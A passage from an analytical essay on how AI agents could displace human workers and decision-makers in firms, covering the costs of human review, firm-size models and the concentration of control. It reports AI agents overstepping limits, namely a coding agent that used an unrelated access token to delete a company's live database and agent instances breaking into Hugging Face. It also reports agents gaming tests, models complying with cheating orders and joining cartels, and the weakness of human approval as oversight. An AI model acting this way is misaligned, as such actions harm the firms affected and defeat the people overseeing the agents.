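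The defenders' best reply is that the speed of adjustment matters more than the final balance of jobs. In a country with 100 million workers, if automation removes a million jobs a year and each displaced worker takes six months to find another, about 500,000 people are out of work at any time as a result, or 0.5% of the workforce. If it removes five million jobs a year and finding another takes 18 months, the figure is 7.5 million, or 7.5%. Everybody eventually finds work in both cases, but in the second the country has a severe recession, and people who miss mortgage payments for a year may lose their homes before new jobs appear. Workers whose new jobs pay a quarter of their old wages, like the product manager, are also employed again without regaining most of their lost spending.

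So a forecast that AI will eventually create as many jobs as it destroys does not rule out the scenario. But the evidence so far on the speed of job losses does count against it. The scenario's first wave of AI layoffs comes in early 2026, yet US payroll data showed no widespread displacement by June. Firms have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, which is slower than dismissing staff and gives governments more time to respond. Banque de France (2026) reports that euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth. Those expectations could change quickly if agents became good enough to run whole departments.

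### Fewer junior posts, fewer experienced people later

Slow hiring is gentler than mass layoffs, but part of the harm comes later, as with the accounting firm that stopped training juniors. Fewer people will have the experience to run a business or to tell when an agent is running it badly.

Journal du Net reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office occupations. Suppose a profession that hires 10,000 juniors a year cuts hiring by 28% for five years, and that 40% of juniors stay and become senior after a decade. A decade later, the profession would gain 2,880 senior people a year instead of 4,000, a total shortfall of 5,600 over five years. The shortfall would occur even if hiring recovered in the sixth year, because the people who weren't hired as juniors would not have gained the experience needed for senior jobs.

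Two things could hide the problem for a while. Business Data Lab (2026) notes that experienced Canadians are working longer, which delays the need to replace them. AI also seems to make experienced people more useful. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people mostly use AI as an aid. One explanation they consider is that AI replaces textbook knowledge but complements skill gained through practice. A firm that pairs its senior staff with agents could therefore do well for years while training almost nobody to replace those staff.

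The shortage could be smaller than calculated. Juniors who work with AI may learn faster, people may move in from other professions, and rising pay for scarce experts would give firms a reason to train people again. But pay would rise only after experts became scarce, and new trainees would then need years to become experts.

Even if agents learn to do senior work too, firms will still need people who can judge that work. Existing reviewers may also lose their skills. An owner who has never negotiated with a supplier can sign the contract her agent gives her, but may not notice that it makes her pay for lamps that arrive broken.

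## The argument that competition removes human decision-makers

An owner who can no longer tell a good contract from a bad one gains little by reading it. If her competitors have stopped reading theirs, she is also paying for hours that they save. Some writers conclude that competition will push people out of business decisions altogether, even if nobody wants this to happen. Their argument has four premises:

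1. AI agents become able to do every job in the business loop, including those that require judgement.
2. Having a person review an agent's decisions then costs a firm more than it saves.
3. Firms that drop review take sales and capital from firms that keep it.
4. Customers, investors and the law do not prevent this.

If all four premises hold, people stop deciding what firms do. Some give up their authority willingly, and others lose it because their firms fail. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a 41% chance. The premises can hold for one type of decision and fail for another, so agents could take over refunds long before they decide which companies to buy.

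### Versions of the argument

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a program that optimises battery designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm. Each replacement raises profits. The company ends up with an algorithm-run investment fund as its owner and other automated companies as its customers. Alexander doubts parts of this story. He notes that companies come into existence to serve human demand and that people had to finance the first ones, so people should remain "the stockholders of last resort".

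His story depends on each company's desire for profit, and he says little about what would happen to a company that kept its people. Other versions centre on competition, comparing it to natural selection. Firms use different agents, copy the ones that make money and abandon the rest. Selection can then favour certain kinds of agents as well as certain firms. An agent that breaks the law when it is unlikely to be caught has more options than one that never does, so it may earn more and spread. As agents make more of the decisions, business also speeds up and becomes harder for people to follow, which gives firms a reason to delegate even more.

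It is also unclear what would replace the human decision-makers. A single agent might run an entire business while one person supplies the idea and collects the profit. If such software became widely available, firms run by people could quickly be at a disadvantage. Or managers might automate one workflow after another, then automate the choice of what to automate next, until they had little left to manage. The law might still require human directors, but they would increasingly rely on AI for advice. This gradual version is closer to current practice in 2026, since most firms still use AI to help with existing tasks.

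Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, name four incentives that could drive this change:

- Competitive pressure arises when agents make better and faster decisions than people, so that firms with strict human oversight fall behind.
- Scalability asymmetries attract investors. Training a skilled buyer takes years, while a firm can copy an agent for the cost of the computing power.
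- Governance gaps make people relatively expensive. Employers have to follow rules on wages, safety and social contributions, and few similar rules apply to agents.
- Anticipatory disinvestment means that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

Because of the governance gaps, the law favours agents as well as failing to stop them, which goes further than the fourth premise. Anticipatory disinvestment could help make the first premise true even if agents stopped improving. If nobody trains as a buyer any more, a mediocre purchasing agent may still be the best buyer available.

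### Jobs that agents cannot yet do

Much of what people do at work depends on tacit knowledge or on their hands, and firms sometimes discover this only after removing the people. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI tools for quality control fell short (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, as saying the company had "mistakenly" believed that AI and a list of design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. The engineers look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory floor, which takes experience that the design requirements evidently did not contain.

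Klarna, a Swedish payment company, started hiring human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted that the company had relied too much on a chatbot to cut costs. Bussewitz also quotes Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who says that companies overlook "invisible work" such as building trust within a team. Job descriptions don't list this work, so companies don't assign it to agents.

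However, people can write down some tacit knowledge. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI can take over any task with measurable results, and that it keeps making more tasks measurable. They describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts turn their experience into data that can train their replacements. Ford's engineers might do this each time they record why a part failed.

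Physical work is a weaker obstacle to this argument than it seems, because an agent can hire people to do it. The agent that ran the Stockholm café couldn't make coffee, so it advertised for baristas. A better agent could replace the café's manager even without the robots needed to replace the baristas.

Nobody knows how many firms have reversed their cuts. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision. Illingworth gives a similar figure, 32%, for US managers who have refilled a role they cut because of AI. These figures suggest that many firms have not changed course, although some may later.

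A larger claim comes from SHL, which sells tests for assessing job candidates and employees. It surveyed 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in Britain online, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 19.1% of the Americans said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them to return. About 160 million people work in the United States, so that share would be roughly 30 million people. US payroll data show no displacement close to that scale. Respondents may have counted changes to their duties, or the sample may have been unusual.

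Reversals can also be partial. Ford hired or promoted the 350 engineers over three years, and it still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality. IBM is tripling its graduate hiring even though an agent answers 94% of its staff's human resources questions, according to Illingworth. Such cases show that firms have overestimated current systems, but they are weaker evidence that a second attempt with better agents would also fail.

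### When review stops paying for itself

Suppose the lamp shop's agent makes routine decisions, such as approving refunds and supplier invoices. Each human review costs $2. An uncorrected error costs the shop $300, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. If *p* is the share of decisions that the agent gets wrong, a review saves the shop an average of 0.6 × $300 × *p*, or $180*p*. A review therefore saves more than it costs only if the error rate is above about 1.1%.

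At an error rate of 0.5%, a review saves the shop 90 cents on average and costs $2, so the shop drops it. But suppose each error also causes $600 of harm to outsiders, such as neighbours whose property a faulty lamp damages. Each review then prevents an average of $2.70 of harm to the shop and outsiders combined, so it is worth keeping.

| Agent's error rate | Average saving to the shop per review | Average saving to the shop and outsiders | What the shop does | What is best overall |
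|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.60 | $10.80 | Keeps review | Keep review |
| 1% | $1.80 | $5.40 | Drops review | Keep review |
| 0.5% | $0.90 | $2.70 | Drops review | Keep review |
| 0.2% | $0.36 | $1.08 | Drops review | Drop review |

Over 10,000 decisions at a 0.5% error rate, dropping review gains the shop $11,000 and costs outsiders $18,000. Their interests conflict when the error rate is between about 0.37% and 1.1%. Below 0.37%, review costs more than all the harm it prevents, so the only reason to keep it is that people value having control.

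Catalini and colleagues expect this pressure to grow because AI keeps getting cheaper, while the cost of checking it depends on human time. If an agent's decision costs $1 and the review costs $2, dropping the review cuts the total by two thirds. If the cost of the decision falls to five cents, dropping the review cuts the total by 98%. They conclude that using unchecked agents becomes "privately rational" even as risks build up for everyone else.

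Review also takes time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes human approval of each command as a bottleneck when coding agents work for hours or many of them work at once. Users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, had been approving 97% of requests before August 2026, when the company began to replace these approvals with an automated check by default for many users.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how often human approval stops dangerous commands. In a coding exercise, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval request that the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the automated check stopped 89%. People caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Of the 116 commands the automated check missed, people stopped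 six.

If the lamp shop's reviewers also caught only 13.6% of errors, review would pay for itself only when the agent's error rate was above 4.9%. Even with harm to outsiders included, the rate would have to be above 1.6%. The case for dropping review is therefore stronger when reviewers are careless.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the testers had little to lose by approving a bad command in somebody else's code. An owner might check transfers from her own bank account more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action, so people may contribute more when they judge a whole plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI can create false confidence when both have the same blind spots, a problem that a test with obviously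 dangerous commands would not reveal.

### Rare losses that change the calculation

Losses can average $300 even when a few are enormous. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental companies. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task, searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data. The founder was still restoring service 30 hours later.

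If one in every 1,000 of the lamp shop's errors cost $500,000 instead of $300, the average error would cost about $800. At a 0.5% error rate, a review would then save the shop $2.40 on average and again be worth its $2 cost, provided reviewers also catch 60% of the large errors.

A careful firm may still be at a competitive disadvantage for years. A shop that makes 10,000 decisions a year without review makes about 50 errors, so it has about a 5% chance of a large loss in a given year. About 61% of such shops would go ten years without one, earning $11,000 more each year than a shop with review. Their owners might attribute this record to good management rather than luck.

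The owners may not bear the whole loss either. If the shop is a limited company worth $100,000, they can lose roughly that much at most, and creditors or victims bear the rest. The average error then costs the owners about $400 and review saves them only $1.20, so they drop review again.

But firms don't have to review every decision. At a 0.5% error rate, a $2 review is worthwhile if an error would cost the firm more than about $667. If the error rate fell to 0.05%, the cutoff would rise to about $6,667. The real cutoffs would be higher because large decisions take longer to review than small ones. Still, this pattern suggests that firms would remove people from small, frequent decisions first and keep them involved in large ones much longer.

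A firm can restore review after something goes wrong, although outsiders may find this hard to confirm. In March 2026, after outages at Amazon's online shop, the Financial Times reported an internal email about requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*. Amazon said the report of new approval requirements was false and that only one incident involved AI tools. Fortune (2026) adds that the newspaper had seen two versions of a meeting document, and that a reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed from the later one. Because these accounts conflict, the case can't be counted as an example of restored review. Even in Amazon's account, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal page, so a person's involvement did not prevent the error.

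### Whether firms without review take over

With a 0.5% error rate and a cost of $300 per error, the shop without review saves $1.10 per decision. If each lamp involves one such decision, the shop could sell a $29 lamp for $27.90 and make the same profit. Shopping agents would detect the price difference, and some customers would switch.

Many firms face much less competitive pressure than a lamp shop. Their customers may have long contracts, trust a familiar brand or find it difficult to move their data. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and the one without human review grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8%. After 20 years, the faster firm has 59% of their combined sales, and the other is still in business. If the faster firm grew by 30% a year instead, it would have 86% after ten years. The argument therefore works only if human review is a large disadvantage or competition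 continues for a very long time.

Customers may also pay more to deal with a person. An executive at SHL told Bussewitz that angry customers want a human on the phone. This preference protects the jobs customers can see. Somebody who calls about a broken lamp may insist on talking to a person but never wonder whether a person chose the supplier or set the price.

Investors might favour firms that remove people even if doing so doesn't improve the business. The same executive said that shareholders may love the job cuts, while companies that reverse them often do so quietly. Capital could then flow towards firms that announce cuts until the losses appear in their accounts. The scalability incentive that Kulveit and colleagues describe could have a similar effect, since investors may pay for expected growth.

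But competition favours whatever works better or costs less, and so far that has sometimes meant bringing people back. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, described savings of "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars from lower warranty and recall costs, SmarterArticles reports. Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a major study of new-car quality, for the first time in 16 years, in the same week that it explained its return to experienced engineers. It was using people and AI together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the engineers. Still, a competitor that removed its engineers to save on salaries would not necessarily have beaten Ford.

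There is very little evidence that firms without human review win customers. None of the 15 new businesses in Andon Labs' three-day trial made a profit. Companies that no longer approve each action a coding agent takes often still check the result. At Adobe, for example, agents build and verify web pages without stopping for approval, but engineers receive the finished changes for review. Such firms could become more competitive by moving people to a later stage without removing them.

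### What liability can and cannot prevent

Agents can do serious harm to firms that never chose to use them. In July 2026, during a security test of an OpenAI system, about 1,200 instances of the system worked together to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When the machine should stop and call a human* (Bolling, 2026) reports that the breach lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised that the company's own agents were responsible.

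The obvious remedy is to make firms pay for such harm. If the lamp shop had to compensate outsiders for the full $600, each error would cost it $900, and it would keep review at any error rate above 0.37%. Catalini and colleagues recommend such liability rules so that reckless firms can't outcompete careful ones. Insurers could strengthen the incentive by charging more to cover unchecked agents.

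Liability works only if victims can find out who harmed them, prove it and collect the money. If only a third of the harm led to payment, an error would cost the shop $500. The shop would still drop review at any error rate below 0.67%, including 0.5%.

Even making a firm pay for all the harm its agent caused would not keep people in charge. Once the agent's error rate fell below 0.37%, paying for its errors would be cheaper than paying reviewers. Liability can make a firm take account of the harm it causes, but it gives the firm no reason to value human decisions for their own sake. Legislators who wanted people to keep making decisions would have to require it directly, and those people would need enough time and skill to evaluate the decisions they sign.

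A requirement that all firms check their agents more could also have side effects. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose agents spend some of their computing capacity on apparent successes, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. This leaves less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each unit of useful AI work more profitable, and because the agents' goal includes profit, they then waste less capacity. Market prices therefore limit the waste somewhat, even without review.

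This restraint weakens if the waste also raises the risk of a loss that affects every firm. The loss would reduce profits but not the agents' reward for apparent success, so the risk makes useful work less attractive to them. Each investor also ignores her own small contribution to that risk.

When all firms in the model spend more on checking, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and offsets part of the benefit. People are therefore not always better off, though they can gain from a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied little waste and little added risk for now. Those estimates are only guesses, but the theory weakens the claim that unchecked agents must cause steadily growing damage.

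### What would confirm or refute each premise

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do every job in the loop | Agents run ordinary firms profitably for years, including product choice and crises, without hidden human help | Firms with much better agents still bring experienced people back for the same jobs |
| Review costs more than it saves | Firms drop review of large decisions, and their total losses, including rare ones, don't rise enough to cancel the savings | Insurers and lenders find that firms with careful review lose less by more than the review costs |
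| Firms without review win | They gain market share over several years from similar firms that keep it | Firms with review grow as fast, or customers pay enough extra to cover its cost |
| Nothing outside the firm prevents this | Firms keep dropping review after lawsuits, new laws and customer complaints | Liability costs, insurance terms or legal duties lead firms to restore it and keep it |

The third claim is the hardest to test. Firms that drop human review early may grow faster because they are better managed or have simpler products. A good comparison would follow firms in the same industry long enough to include rare disasters, and would count the firms that failed. It would also have to record which decisions people still reviewed, since knowing that a company "uses agents" does not show that.

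### Who would lose their position

Workers, managers, directors and owners have different kinds of power, and competition affects each of them differently.

| Position | What competition could do | What protects it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Replace them wherever agents or robots cost less | Physical skill, tacit knowledge, customers who want a person |
| Managers | Replace them in frequent decisions that use digital information | Large or unusual decisions, trust among staff |
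| Directors | Make them depend on AI advice | Low cost, few decisions, legal duties |
| Owners | Shrink the value of firms that fall behind | Property rights |

Many workers make few decisions about what the firm does, so replacing them can raise profits without changing who is in charge. A warehouse with no human packers may still have a human manager who chooses its suppliers and prices.

The argument applies most directly to managers. They make many of the frequent decisions that are expensive to review, and much of their information is already digital. Even so, a firm might replace a manager who approves invoices but keep one who settles disputes between departments.

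Competition gives companies little reason to remove directors to save money. Ten directors who earn $250,000 each cost $2.5 million a year, which is 0.025% of sales at a company that sells $10 billion worth of goods a year. A rival without a board could hardly use that saving to undercut it. Keeping directors would become a serious disadvantage only if they made much worse decisions than an agent, or made them much too late. They are more likely to keep their seats and rely on the agent's recommendations.

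A cheaper agent can't replace an owner the way it can replace an employee. If the lamp shop's agent does everything, the owner still keeps the shop and its profits, and she can sell the business or replace the agent. She can lose her wealth if the shop fails, but a successful agent makes her richer. In Alexander's story, an algorithm chooses the fund's investments, but people might still own the fund. They would keep the income and the right to take back the decisions, though that right is less useful if they no longer understand the business or can't find anyone else to run it.

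## How agent-run firms could concentrate control

Competition removes managers more easily than owners, and it could make some owners more powerful. An owner who no longer needs employees has fewer people to persuade and fewer who can stop her. If agents also let her company grow far larger than people could manage, she might decide what much of an industry does.

### Sales, ownership and decisions

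People who warn that AI will concentrate economic power may mean that a few firms will make most of the sales, that a few people will own the firms, or that a few people will decide what the firms do. Any of these can happen without the other two.

| What becomes concentrated | Example | What can stay dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | One company sells nine in ten lamps | Ownership, if a million savers hold its shares |
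| Ownership | One investor owns 200 lamp shops that compete with each other | Sales, and daily decisions if each shop has its own manager |
| Decisions | 200 shops with 200 owners let one AI supplier's agent choose their stock and prices | Sales and ownership |

Economists often measure the concentration of sales with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. The index is 1 for a single firm with the whole market, 0.1 for ten equal firms, and 0.005 for 200 equal lamp shops. It would still be 0.005 if all 200 shops handed their decisions to the same supplier of AI agents, so an authority that watched only sales would not notice the change.

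Someone can also control a single company while owning little of it. A founder with 10% of the shares has 53% of the votes if each of her shares carries ten votes and all the others carry one.

Pinter models firms that have separate owners but let a common provider direct their AI. The owners still do the hiring, but the provider decides how its clients' agents use their computing capacity. The provider is large enough to affect wages and the risk of a loss that hits every firm. Useful AI work raises the wages its clients pay, which gives a large provider a reason to hold some of it back. But a provider that serves a quarter of all firms also takes far more of a shared loss into account than one small firm's agent would, and this can outweigh the wage effect. Concentrating decisions might therefore reduce some risks, though the owners would depend on the provider's judgement of how much risk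 to take.

### Why one firm does not employ everyone

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist and why one big firm does not carry out all production. He argued that firms exist because buying every piece of work on the market is expensive, since the buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a separate contract each time. An employer instead makes one contract, in which the employee agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

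Managing work has costs too, and Coase expected them to rise as a firm grows. Managers make more mistakes about where people and equipment are most useful, especially if the work is varied or spread over many locations. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as using the market or leaving the work to another firm.

AI agents could reduce both kinds of cost. Suppose the lamp shop needs product photographs. Finding and bargaining with a freelancer costs $60 on top of the fee, while supervising an employee who takes the same photographs costs $50, so the shop employs someone. If agents cut the cost of bargaining to $10 and supervision to $20, the shop should switch to freelancers and become a smaller firm. If they cut bargaining to $30 and supervision to $5, the shop should keep the photographer and may bring other work inside as well. Coase saw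 that the telephone could also make firms larger or smaller, because it made it easier both to manage distant offices and to deal with other firms.

Hadfield and Koh suspect that the limits on firm size come from human traits that AI agents lack. People can explain only part of what they know, and most would rather not work, so a large company spends a lot on meetings and supervision. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to train them not to shirk. But agents could be harder to manage than people if nobody fully understands their goals, and they might cheat in ways human supervisors cannot detect.

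### Competence and coordination

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), by the Google DeepMind economists and AI researchers Imas, Koh and Legg, turns Coase's question into a mathematical model of firms that can employ people, AI agents or both. The model separates competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is the ability to work well with others, for example by passing on information without losing important details.

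In their main example, a firm with *m* workers produces this much per worker:

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

Here *L* is the firm's competence and *c* is its workers' average coordination. The middle factor represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The last factor represents the difficulty of working with more colleagues, which keeps growing if *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest at this size:

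best size = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

Competence does not appear in this second formula. Doubling workers' competence doubles output at every size, so the best size stays the same.

| Coordination | Best size of the firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | about 17 |
| 0.97 | about 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or above | No upper limit from coordination |

Most people in the example have a coordination of 0.75. Six coders produce 5.0 units each in one firm and 3.6 each working alone. Twelve coders in one firm would produce only 4.8 each, so they do better as two firms of six.

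A firm's competence depends on its workers' mix of skills. Suppose a coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and a writer scores the reverse. The model combines a firm's average scores with a harmonic mean, a kind of average that a low score pulls down sharply. A team of coders has a competence of 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 for each skill and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. An AI system can therefore do better than each person on a test of both skills and still be less competent than a team of people. Adding more copies of the system doesn't raise its competence, because every copy has the same weaknesses.

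Human coordination stays below 1 partly because people have limited attention and their own career interests. Copies of an AI model could in principle share all their work and pursue exactly the same goal. If their coordination rose above 1, each additional agent would make the others more productive, and a larger firm would always produce more per agent than a smaller one. In a large enough market, one AI-only firm would then produce almost all the output, even if its agents were only moderately good at their tasks, and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration would approach 1.

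Human firms can survive in a small market, where the giant firm would run out of customers before it could benefit from its size. Better coordination can eventually shrink the giant firm's workforce, because fewer agents can produce everything customers want to buy. A count of its workers or agents would then understate its dominance.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

Agents can replace people inside a firm or put the firm out of business. In one version of the example, people and agents work together in the same firm. Imas and colleagues hold the agents' coordination at 0.96 and raise their score for both tasks from 3 to 3.4. The firm reduces its human specialists continuously, from 4.58 to none by the time the score reaches about 3.3. (The model allows fractions of a worker.)

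In the other version, people and agents work in separate firms. The agents' competence stays at 4, which is below the human team's 5, and only their coordination improves. An agent costs as much as the lowest wage people will accept, so whichever firm produces more per worker is cheaper. The formula gives these results:

| Agents' coordination | Best size of an AI-only firm | Output per agent | Output per person in the best human team |
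|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| 0.84 | 9.9 | 13.4 | 13.8 |
| 0.86 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 | 15.6 | 13.8 |

The AI-only firms become cheaper once coordination reaches about 0.85, and all twelve human specialists lose their jobs at that point. The agents are still worse at the tasks than the human team, so tests of individual skill might not reveal the risk beforehand. Imas and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how the output of a group of identical agents changes as the group grows.

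The drop is abrupt partly because customers in the model immediately buy from the cheapest firm. With long contracts and familiar brands, human-run firms would probably lose their customers over several years.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, anyone can rent unlimited copies of a single type of AI at a fixed price. Every industry is competitive, so firms only break even, and a newcomer can replace the whole industry by offering everyone a better deal. Even the giant firm therefore makes no monopoly profit. A real company with nearly all the sales could probably raise prices, because a challenger would need a lot of money and time to match its size.

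The model does not include shareholders or directors, so its giant firm could have one owner or millions. Concentrated sales do not by themselves mean that a few people would be in control.

Imas and colleagues stress that their results are scenarios, "not empirical forecasts", and call the formula in the example a little ad hoc. They expect regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts to prevent a single giant firm from forming in practice.

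Current agents also appear to be far from the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Ord (2026), who estimates that a group's output grows in proportion to its size raised to an exponent between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the number of agents therefore raises output by about 39% to 60%. If those exponents were the coordination scores in the example, the best size would be between two and five agents. Groups of agents may be worth more than this, because the estimate does not count the value of finishing sooner.

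Agents can also coordinate on the wrong thing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had exchanged 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised. Much of this discussion was based on false beliefs about how they would be graded on the test. A company would gain little from agents that cooperate this readily if it could not choose what they cooperate on.

### When doing more work makes a firm better at it

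Large firms could also gain an advantage from the automation feedback loop that Hadfield and Koh describe, in which agents produce training data as they work and the firm uses those data to improve them. The firm's costs fall, so it can win more customers, and serving those customers produces more data. Companies staffed by people also learn from experience, but they have to train each new employee, whereas a firm that uses agents can copy an improvement to all of them at once.

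Suppose a firm's cost per order falls by 10% each time the total number of orders it has handled doubles. A firm that has handled 800,000 orders is three doublings ahead of one that has handled 100,000, so its cost per order is about 27% lower. The larger firm could undercut the smaller one and still make a profit.

By the same arithmetic, the smaller firm can catch up, because it needs only another 100,000 orders for its next 10% saving, while the leader needs another 800,000. Whether the lead lasts depends on how much an agent still learns from the last million orders. Data that firms use to predict demand have diminishing returns, and Hadfield and Koh argue that agents that keep improving with more data could escape this limit. That claim is speculative and may hold for only some jobs. An agent that packs standard boxes probably has less left to learn after a million orders than one that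 negotiates unusual contracts.

Agents could also help a firm enter new industries. If an agent's training in selling lamps helps it sell furniture, its owner can enter the furniture market without building a new team. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms, each operating in many industries. Sales within each industry might look no more concentrated than before, even though the same few firms operated across them.

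The firm that does the work may not own the data. If the lamp shop and its rivals all rent agents from one supplier, and their contracts let the supplier train on their records, each shop's data will improve the agents its competitors use. The supplier then gains a lasting advantage, while the shops stay roughly equal.

### Dependence on a few AI suppliers

A firm that relies on an AI supplier can be in a weak bargaining position even if it has no competitors. If the lamp shop's only alternative to its $200-a-month agent is to rehire an assistant for $2,500 a month, the supplier could raise the price to almost $2,500 before the owner had a reason to leave. If another supplier offers an equally good agent for $300 a month, and switching costs the shop $1,200, or $100 a month over a year, the limit is about $400.

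Firms that have already cut their staff and reorganised around AI could face what economists call a hold-up problem. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that the leading AI companies could take much of these firms' profit. They could also threaten to deny a customer access. A customer might not be able to prove that a supplier had deliberately made its agent worse.

Hold-up is easiest where customers have few alternatives, and the Bank of England's advisory panel heard that this is the case in finance. A supplier's market share is only a rough guide to its power over customers. A company with 30% of the market has more power over customers who can't leave than a company with 70% has over customers who could all switch in a week.

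Computing power may be harder to replace than the models. Carvalho reports that the chips for one data centre built by the AI company xAI cost three to four billion dollars, with a tenfold expansion planned. Companies that can spend this much may also buy energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that use AI. Carvalho imagines an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the world economy in this way, helped by governments that want to stay ahead of rival countries. He presents it as an unlikely worst case. It depends on advanced AI remaining expensive to build and on governments loosening the rules for a few favoured companies.

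### Employees who can refuse, resign or report

An owner's legal right to decide doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry out her decision. If she orders her accountant to hide a debt from the bank, the accountant can refuse, resign or report her. If the accountant resigns, the owner has to spend time and money finding a replacement, even if nobody outside the firm learns the reason. Employees also talk to each other, so an order that needs many people's help is hard to keep secret.

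The same dependence limits political leaders. *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that advanced AI could remove this constraint.

There is some evidence that AI systems have followed dishonest orders more often than people have. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes 13 studies by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) with more than 8,000 participants. In one task, participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Some wrote instructions for an agent, either a person or a language model, to report for them. When clearly told to cheat, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. In a game about reporting income for tax, people complied 26% of the time and the model 61%.

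The difference grows when a plan needs several helpers. If five employees must all cooperate and each independently complies 42% of the time, the plan succeeds about 1.3% of the time, compared with about 70% for five agents that each independently comply 93% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so the real figure for agents could be closer to 93%. These calculations probably exaggerate the protection that employees provide, because people follow their colleagues' example, fear losing their jobs and may be replaced if they refuse. The models in the experiments are also several generations old.

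Owners may not need to order an agent to cheat in order to profit from its cheating. In an experiment on reporting die rolls, 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they could only tell a machine how much to favour profit over accuracy. Explicitly forbidding the machine to cheat worked best among the safeguards the researchers tried, but an owner who profits from cheating is unlikely to add that instruction.

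Developers can train agents to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic observes that such people have historically needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks, much as an employee might refuse to break competition law. Training does not guarantee this behavior, since some Claude models joined cartels in the vending simulations.

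An AI agent that refuses to take part in wrongdoing may still not report it. Claude's constitution discusses a case in which Claude discovers that a client is running a massive fraud, and advises it to raise concerns or stop working rather than take more drastic action on its own. Claude may not know the whole situation, somebody may have faked the evidence, and a mistake could recur in many conversations at once. These are good reasons for caution, but that caution may leave an owner with only AI agents at less risk of exposure than one with human employees.

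Agents could in some ways be better placed than people to report wrongdoing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) notes that an agent may be able to observe the behaviour and internal operation of other agents, as well as its user and the company that made it. An honest agent in the accounts department might therefore notice a fraud that a human accountant would miss. But it also warns that attackers could exploit a reporting channel to obtain confidential information. Even firms that had done nothing wrong would therefore have reason to avoid agents with such a channel.

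If the same model runs a thousand firms and reliably refuses to hide debts, no owner can get around the refusal by asking another copy. That could work better than relying on a thousand accountants, some of whom would give in. But the company that trains the model would then largely decide what it refuses to do. The check on owners would be stronger only if something also limited that company.

### Why control could stay dispersed

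AI agents make it cheaper to start a business as well as to expand one. An owner who once needed a bookkeeper, a designer and a buyer might now start alone. Imas and colleagues cite Kim and Koning (2026), who found that start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable start-ups and have a smaller share of managers. This fits what Imas and colleagues' model predicts for agents that are competent but coordinate badly. If a thousand people who used to work for one company each ran a small firm, many more people would make business decisions.

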